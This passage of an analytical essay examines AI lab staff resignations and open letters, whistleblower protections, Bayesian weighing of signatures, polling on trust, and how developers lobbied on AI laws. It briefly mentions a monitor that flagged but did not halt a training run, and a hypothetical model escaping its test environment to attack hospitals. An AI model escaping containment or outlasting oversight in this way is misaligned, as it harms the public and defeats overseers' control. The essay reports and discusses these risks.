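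His main example, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public. He revealed more when he said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a reactor meltdown or financial collapse. 华尔街见闻 also recounts a later failure in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Engineers can learn more from a delay like that than from any estimate of the chance of extinction, because they can find out why it happened and fix it.

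OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of Robinson's examples, but not his complaint that a company sprinting from one launch to the next cannot take enough care.

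### Bengio's appeal

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Bengio addressed his letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He began by admitting that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and that he changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. He suspects that lab employees may be deceiving themselves in the same way.

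He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of shipping its next model. He thought the speeches Altman and Amodei had just given to the UN Security Council were very similar to his own, but he did not think they were acting like leaders who believed they had a choice. He rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He also does not expect governments to regulate in time. He therefore turns to the researchers, because the companies still need their labour.

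Bengio has his own interest in concerned staff leaving. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". He had also just announced more than $200 million for its work from Canada and Germany. His appeal deserves some suspicion because he is also recruiting. But LawZero gives researchers somewhere to go, and they could accept his argument and work somewhere else.

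#### Would leaving slow anything down?

Researchers who leave can slow work on making models more capable even if, as the usual objection goes, their company would hire someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher does 10 units of this work a year. Her employer replaces her with a rival's researcher who does 8, and the rival fills its vacancy with a newcomer who does 5. Her old employer loses only 2 units, but the two companies' combined output falls from 18 to 13. That is a loss of 5 units, compared with 10 if nobody had replaced her.

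The same arithmetic works against Bengio when the person who leaves was doing safety research. The labs would then lose 5 units of safety research instead, unless she could continue her work outside. Benton plans to do something like this at METR, which he was about to join when he wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He doubts that politicians will agree to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what is happening at the frontier, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. But his new job depends on companies granting access, and many kinds of safety research need models that labs don't share.

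Bengio's case is therefore strongest for people like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. It is weaker for safety researchers, although he addresses his appeal to anyone who puts safety first.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to try voice first. Managers are also more likely to listen to someone who might leave.

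Coxon and Robinson drew more attention to their concerns by leaving, while Hubinger spoke out without leaving. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees said they might quit unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that employees' letters work when they put this kind of pressure on management, and doubted that the July statement would succeed because it was meant to change US government policy.

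Staff could make a similar threat over safety, for example by refusing to train a more powerful model until their company had published the conditions under which it would stop. But they would need far more support than the July statement had, since fewer than one in ten Anthropic employees signed even that mild request on the first day. They may also have limited time. Mowshowitz expects lab employees to lose their leverage, which seems likely if AI takes over more of their work.

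#### The case for staying

Concerned staff who stay may be able to stop an unsafe launch. Constantin reports that OpenAI abandoned the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the week of Robinson's essay, after it failed the company's own safety tests. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models. Employees had to run the safety tests and report the failure, and less worried employees might have set easier tests. But OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, so its safety staff may not deserve all the credit.

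Staff who stay also keep their access to evidence. Bengio concedes that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. Coxon's knowledge of unreleased models will soon be out of date, while Hubinger can keep comparing Anthropic's plans with its latest systems.

Benton writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped because they fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. The fear makes sense for jobs that involve judgement, such as deciding whether a worrying test result should delay a launch. If only the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice, their colleagues will make those decisions without them.

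Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, returned in September 2026 to join the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee that has the final say on safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻. His seat gives him a power to block decisions that hardly any employee has. He warned at the time of a serious risk that AI would cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson quoted that warning in his essay. The two had much the same fear but moved in opposite directions within a month.

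Hirschman saw a trap in such reasoning. Someone who leaves an organisation that could harm everyone is still exposed to the harm, and the worse that harm might be, the more important it seems to stay and prevent it. The argument for staying therefore grows stronger as the organisation becomes more dangerous, and it includes no point at which someone should leave. Coxon noticed something similar at the labs, where he thought people had accepted the race and were keeping their heads down. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, and telling someone outside the company.

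Robinson's experience also suggests that staff who count on having influence may have less than they expect. He had drafted the company's main safety policy, but he wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He concluded that the push for safety had to come from outside.

### What the law protects

The choice between speaking and leaving depends partly on whether an employer may punish someone who speaks. The Right to Warn signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. According to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, Bengio counted whistleblower protection among the strengths of California's SB 1047 in 2024. The governor vetoed that bill, but SB 53, which California passed a year later, provided some of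 the missing protection.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company |
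| EU whistleblower directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of companies with publicly traded shares | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor |

SB 53 can therefore protect someone who reports a lawful but dangerous practice. The danger must be specific, and it must be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A safety tester who learned that a model could escape its test environment and attack hospitals would have a good claim, but a tester whose only concern was that the whole industry was moving too fast probably would not. Large developers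 must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

The European rules protect some people who go public, for instance when there is an imminent danger and reporting through official channels would not help. But they cover only breaches of the law. These include some practices that would be legal in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect American employees and contractors in any role who tell the authorities or their company about a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law.

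SB 53 would probably not have covered Coxon even if he had stayed, because he trained models and did not manage their risks. Robinson's job was much closer to those the act covers, but the act does not protect an essay in a magazine. Employees who go to the press can still be fired, and leaks are a sensitive subject at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had parted with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information shortly before Robinson resigned. The Right to Warn signers asked for protection when every other route has failed, but in the United States that is still largely a matter of each company's own policy.

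## What a developer's signature is evidence of

Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he resigned, whereas an executive who signs a one-sentence statement gives up almost nothing. Most people would find the resignation more convincing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to work out how much more convincing it should be. Experiments and polls give some idea of how people actually respond, which can be quite different.

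### How far a signature should move a reader

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To find the new odds after someone signs or resigns, multiply the old odds by a number called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the act if the danger is real ÷ probability of the act if it is not)

If a person would do the same thing whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the act is not evidence for or against the danger.

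Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless developers slow down. The probabilities in the first two rows are only illustrations.

| | Executive signs a statement | Employee resigns and forfeits shares |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the danger is real | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability if it is not | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 10 |
| New odds | 0.3 | 2.5 |
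| Reader's belief afterwards | 23% | 71% |
| Reader's belief if the act does not happen | 17% | 19% |

The executive's signature is weak evidence that the danger is real, because signing takes minutes and makes the company look responsible even if the danger is imaginary. The employee's resignation is strong evidence, although it was unlikely in either case. Only one employee in twenty would resign if the danger were real, but that is ten times as many as would resign if it were not.

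Amodei's supporters and critics disagree largely about the second row, the probability that the executive would sign if there were no danger. Supporters think that a company with shares to sell would rarely warn of disaster without good grounds. If the probability of signing without danger were only 0.2, the same signature would raise the reader's belief to 43%. Critics who think that the warnings attract investors would set the first two rows almost equal, and the signature would then be almost no evidence of danger.

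#### From sincere belief to danger

The 71% figure depends on the assumption that people are more likely to believe in the danger if it is real. A resignation is direct evidence that the person believes in the danger, but it is evidence of the danger itself only if that assumption holds.

Suppose that only employees who believe in the danger resign, and that one in ten of them does. To get the probabilities in the table, half of the employees would have to believe in the danger if it were real, and only one in twenty if it were not. But labs may attract people who were already worried. If a quarter of the employees would believe in the danger even if it were not real, the probability of a resignation in that case rises from 0.005 to 0.025. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to 2, and the reader should raise the probability that the danger is real from 20% to 33%.

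A bigger sacrifice would not solve this problem, because it would only make the reader surer that the employee is sincere.

Sincere experts also disagree with one another. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers to rate a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for three of them:

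| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part. The participants included roughly ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and fewer than twenty people from industry, who did not necessarily work at frontier developers. But the gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is probably too wide to be an accident of sampling.

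People presumably choose safety work because they are worried, so a warning from a safety researcher is less surprising than the same warning from someone who trains or sells models, and by Bayes' rule it should change a reader's mind less. By this reasoning, Coxon, who worked on pretraining, was a more informative witness than a safety researcher who gave up as much by resigning. But safety researchers may know more about the danger, which would make their warnings stronger evidence.

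Field also found that the respondents who worried least knew the least about alignment research. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps only people who already worry bother to study them. Neither a survey taken at one time nor a list of signatures can distinguish between these explanations.

#### A thousand names from one campaign

Multiplying the odds again for every name on a petition overstates the evidence. If each signature had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, twenty executives' signatures would raise the reader's probability from 20% to 91%. A thousand would produce odds of more than 10^78 to 1, which is more certainty than any petition can justify.

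The multiplication is valid only if the signers decide independently. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 read the same text in the same week, just after the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of them worked for four companies, and Anthropic's staff could see their chief executive's name on the list. Whatever persuaded the first hundred signers probably persuaded many of the next nine hundred.

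A better method is to treat the whole campaign as one observation. If organisers would collect a thousand names with a probability of 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.4 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a reader who thought the danger 20% likely to be real should raise that to 33%. An extra name adds most when the signer has seen something the others have not. A signature from an engineer at a rival lab who has watched a different model misbehave adds more evidence than one from another member of a team that has already signed.

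A long list can still help rivals to coordinate, as Schulman hoped it would, but it does not make the danger any more likely.

#### People who do not sign

If a signature raises the reader's estimate, its absence must lower it. In the first example, an executive's refusal to sign lowers the estimate from 20% to 17%. An employee's decision to stay in the job lowers it only to 19%, because most employees would stay anyway. "If they really believed it, they would quit" is therefore a weak argument against the danger. It is a somewhat better argument against one person's sincerity, if there is reason to expect that person to quit.

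Silence and open dissent should be treated differently. Meta's leaders left the 2023 extinction statement unsigned and also dissented openly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S.", and the company's president of global affairs compared the discussion to a "moral panic".

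A reader who counts Demis Hassabis's signature as evidence about the danger should also count LeCun's dissent. Both deserve less weight because each man's company had an interest in how AI was regulated. Meta stood to gain if governments left its open models unregulated, much as critics say Anthropic stands to gain from rules it already follows.

### Why people signed the pause letter

A signature is also hard to interpret if the signer disagrees with the text. In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this problem for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Most of the people they quote are academics, so the answers apply more to outside experts than to developers.

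Almost none of them had signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed really expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and his colleague Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

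The signatories mainly wanted the letter to get attention. Some, including the roboticist Alan Winfield, wanted to reach regulators. Winfield said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted to reach the public or the developers themselves. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", because a company that wanted to slow down could point to it.

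Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and nobody peer-reviewed it. People with reservations may also have been more willing to be interviewed. But the interviewees read and approved how the paper presents them, and Vardi's remark is hard to misunderstand.

Every signatory who took part agreed that AI was developing too fast. A reader of the letter could safely infer that from a signature, but not that the signer feared extinction or even wanted the pause. Soares made the same complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, whose wording was deliberately loose. The pause letter was much more specific, yet people with very different opinions signed it, so specific wording is not enough to make a signature show what the signer believes. The personal comments that some of the July signers added are better evidence of their views.

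### Whether people care who is speaking

No published experiment appears to have compared lab employees with outside experts as sources of warnings about AI. Claims that developers' names increase or reduce a call's persuasiveness therefore rest on related experiments and guesswork.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the closest design, a Chinese online experiment from April 2026 with 635 adults. Each participant looked for 40 seconds at an invented social media post about a risk from AI, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and then rated its credibility. The dataset's public description gives no results. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could miss a small difference between companies and scientists. It also tested posts in a company's name, which readers may treat differently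 from a warning by an employee who has something to lose.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a larger test with 2,142 people in the United States. Participants read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet about AI's environmental benefits or its environmental harms, except for a control group, which read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group's average was 8.5.

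| Message | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when a news outlet delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message mattered a great deal, but its source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, a preference for refrigerators with AI. With so many outcomes, that one result could easily be chance. But the two sources were not very different, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found. Neither source had money at stake, and the experiment did not include a company executive.

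#### Doctors and drug companies

Medical researchers have tested the effect of a financial interest more directly. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes an experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues with 269 American physicians. The physicians read summaries of invented trials of three imaginary drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and the summaries named either a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no one as the funder.

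In a study by Kesselheim's team, physicians were less willing to believe and act on a trial's results if a drug company had paid for it, even when the trial was large and well designed. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with industry funding as with NIH funding. The team found this worrying because they thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods. The result suggests that experts might also discount a sound warning about AI because it came from an AI lab.

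Two later experiments did not find the same effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each of a real trial funded by a drug company. Confidence in the conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the funder than when it did not, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' conflicts of interest. Neither difference was statistically significant. The team had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, and the data are compatible with a fall of as much as 1.3 points.

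Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, surveyed 395 Dutch psychiatrists about a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it did not, practically the same. Yet when asked directly, they strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results. They seem not to have applied this general opinion to the summary.

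The Dutch experiment also tested an idea that supporters of developers' participation rely on, that people should be more credible when they speak against their own interest. Half of the psychiatrists read that a new drug had worked better than an established one, and the other half read that it had not. The psychiatrists rated the disappointing result 0.81 points more credible. If they had been considering the funder's interest, this difference should have been larger when the drug's manufacturer had paid for the study, but it was not. They may have distrusted good news about new drugs regardless of who funded the research.

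The experiments' results may differ because Kesselheim's physicians read more than one summary and could notice that the funder changed, whereas each French or Dutch doctor read only one. Similarly, a person who reads about an open letter in the news usually has no similar letter from independent professors to compare it with. If this explanation is right, most readers may neither trust developers more for speaking against their interest nor trust them less for having an interest. Politicians and journalists who compare several letters are more likely to do both.

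#### What campaigns have changed

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, doubt that famous signatories have mobilised the public at all. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both 2023 statements. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. Searches are a crude measure, since people can change their minds without looking anything up.

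The team also asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI and choose the ones most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about concrete risks also did better than appeals to consensus, and a long list of experts is an appeal of that kind.

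*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement in July 2023, two months after it appeared. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a survey the following year. A single poll taken after the statement cannot show whether voters were influenced by its signatories or already held that view.

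### Trust in companies, scientists and government

Polls regularly find that more people distrust AI companies than trust them, but the questions differ. For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Morning Consult asked Americans about a range of institutions. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports a Bentley University and Gallup survey about businesses in general. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked who should regulate AI. Trippenbach's team used an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

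| Poll | Subject or wording of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, June 2025 | Whether AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind | 33% believed they do, 42% that they don't |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly | Distrust exceeded trust by 14 points |
| Bentley–Gallup, 2026 | "Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly?" | 31% said not at all |
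| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom people trust to regulate AI | Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first |

None of these questions measures whether people believe a company when it warns about its own product. Someone who doesn't trust Anthropic to use AI responsibly could find its warnings more alarming for that reason. The polls are better evidence of who people think should check the companies. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

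AI companies are not unusually distrusted compared with other institutions. Morning Consult found that distrust exceeded trust by 18 points for large technology companies and 22 points for news organisations, and the federal government also scored worse than AI companies. The only people Americans trusted on balance to use AI responsibly were themselves, their families and their friends.

Trust in some of the groups involved in AI governance differs by party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans of the US government's ability "to regulate use of AI effectively". An October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind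 differed by party. A petition signed only by professors would therefore not seem neutral to everyone. Distrust of big technology companies, by contrast, crosses party lines, as Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI down or banning advanced systems, and people who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulation.

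Developers' signatures might therefore be most useful with people who trust the industry and see no need for limits. Professors and campaigners would find these people hard to persuade, but they might listen to Altman or Amodei. People who distrust the companies mostly want limits already, so a developer's signature adds less. Nobody has tested this, and a one-time survey cannot establish that trust in companies causes opposition to limits.

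### Whether outside experts are disinterested

The public's preference for independent experts assumes that people can recognise one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose.

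One of the five, Joelle Pineau, was Meta's vice president for AI research. The others had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. These roles were public knowledge, but the article listed only their university affiliations. In October 2024, its authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", without naming any.

Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article, so they had a reason to look for faults in it. They also chose it as an example, so the figure of five in seventeen can't be used to estimate how common such ties are among academics. The figure is consistent with a much larger sample of social media research, in which Bak-Coleman's team found that authors often did not disclose recent links to technology companies. Casper's team also cites earlier work in which a large majority of the computer science professors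 covered had at some time worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

Of the five, only Pineau worked for a frontier developer. If only the largest labs count as developers, the founders of smaller companies could pass as outside experts, although new rules might affect their businesses just as much. A reader who wants to know whether an expert is disinterested should therefore check for ties to any company the proposed policy would affect.

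Bayes' rule can illustrate how much it matters when authors leave such ties out. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that binding rules on AI would be premature. A professor with no stake might have a 20% chance of signing an article calling for delay if the rules were premature and a 10% chance if they were not, so the professor's signature would move the reader to 67%. A company founder might have a 40% chance of signing if the rules were premature and a 35% chance if they were not, so the founder's signature would move the reader only to 53%. A reader who mistook the founder for a disinterested professor would move to 67% instead of 53%. Disclosure would let readers correct for this, although the French and Dutch doctors apparently made little use of it.

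## What developers have done when laws were proposed

A company can support restraint in an open letter without saying what limits it would accept. It is harder to stay vague about a bill, because a bill contains thresholds, deadlines and penalties. A company that objects to one of them usually has to tell legislators in writing, and readers can then compare that letter with the company's public statements.

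### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by use. It classified software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, subject to strict standards, but not spam filters. The draft did not adequately address general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which customers could use for either task. In 2022, EU governments began working on rules that might have treated many such models as high-risk.

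OpenAI objected in a white paper it sent to European officials that September, which *Time* published the following June. The company argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers might put it to risky uses. Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever put a model to such a use. That would have moved much of the work from a few large developers to their many customers, who know less about how the models behave.

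On 24 May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He took this back two days later and signed the extinction statement four days after that. He could fear extinction and still think the draft act was a poor remedy, but it was the closest any Western legislature had come to imposing binding duties on developers of models like OpenAI's.

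Meta's Yann LeCun was among more than 150 executives and researchers who warned in a June 2023 letter that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act would harm the continent's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules on foundation models. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied their governments against strict rules. The strongest late resistance came from these companies, which were far behind the American labs and trying to catch up.

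The EU's 2024 law did not label general-purpose models high-risk, but it gave their developers separate duties. Most must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI was therefore still regulated, and its lobbying may not be why it avoided the high-risk label, since Parliament had its own reasons for preferring separate duties.

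### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Early versions would have created a new state agency and let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm occurred.

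Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness caused a catastrophe, and it wanted Wiener to remove the proposed agency and the penalties that applied before any harm occurred. Wiener's amendments in August removed the agency and limited those penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Although Anthropic had obtained most of what it asked for, Amodei stopped short of endorsing the bill. He told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain.

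OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. He argued that the federal government should make such rules, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had told a US Senate committee that an agency should license the most capable models, a step SB 1047 did not require. Kwon's preference for federal law could explain the difference between the two positions, and OpenAI's later conduct in Washington bears on whether it does.

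Meta's main complaint was about open models. In its June letter, it argued that it was unfair to hold developers responsible for what others did with a model after downloading it. Google also opposed the bill. Musk, who then owned xAI, called it a tough call but thought that California "should probably pass" it. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs also urged Newsom to sign, many of them contradicting their employers.

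Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, and could miss a smaller model used dangerously. Anthropic's amendments made the bill easier to sign, but they also removed the state's main way to punish recklessness before anyone was hurt. The veto doesn't show whether the amendments were good policy.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose what they do. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect certain whistleblowers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. Before passing the bill, the legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

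Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." Anthropic gave up little by supporting the bill. Earlier that year, Amodei had pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies although no federal law required them to, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. But the law made it harder for Anthropic to stop publishing its policy, even under less careful future managers.

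OpenAI did not support the bill. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have left California with little power of its own over the company. After Newsom signed, OpenAI and Meta spoke favorably of the law. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, had opposed the bill.

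OpenAI's lawyers also subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group that backed SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, complained that the lawyers had demanded documents about the bill. OpenAI replied that the subpoena concerned its lawsuit with Musk, and that it wanted to know who was funding Encode. Answering a subpoena, whatever its purpose, is a much greater burden for a group with a handful of staff than for OpenAI.

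New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version went further than California's SB 53 and barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to be more like California's.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
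| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists the RAISE Act among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. Anthropic did help to pass the final version, but it took no official position when an earlier, stronger version passed. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the stronger version was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote the bill, replied that it did not apply to small companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the weaker final version and called for a federal law.

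Illinois has since gone beyond both states. Its law, SB 315, will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Amodei includes SB 315 among the laws Anthropic supported.

### The attempts to override state law

In March 2025, OpenAI's advice to the White House on a national AI plan asked for something close to federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. OpenAI wanted relief from hundreds of state bills and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return. Since the partnership would be voluntary, this weakens the explanation that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 only because it wanted the federal government to regulate. Google's submission also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

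Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the freeze. Amodei publicly opposed the freeze. According to CryptoSlate, he argued that AI would change long before the ten years were up, and that the freeze could leave regulators with no active oversight. He asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

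Anthropic's opposition to the freeze is the best evidence that it sometimes acts against its commercial interest. A decade without state rules would have saved Anthropic and every other lab money and legal trouble. The position also annoyed the administration. It may have helped the company recruit and sell to cautious customers, but those benefits are modest compared with the risk of angering a government that could, and later did, force it to withdraw its models.

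Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different bargain in June 2026. Their Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading labs twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

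In July, the two representatives moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set duties that depend on a developer's size, including risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also make these standards uniform across the country. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

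Companies often defend pre-emption by saying that it is hard to obey fifty different laws. This is a real problem for small firms and when rules conflict. The argument is less convincing for incident reports, because a lab that must report to New York within 72 hours can send the same report to California, where the deadline is 12 days later.

### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

*Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have burdened companies and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find serious security flaws. He now wanted the government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests before release.

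A qualified third party would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or order its withdrawal. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism in how the government used this power.

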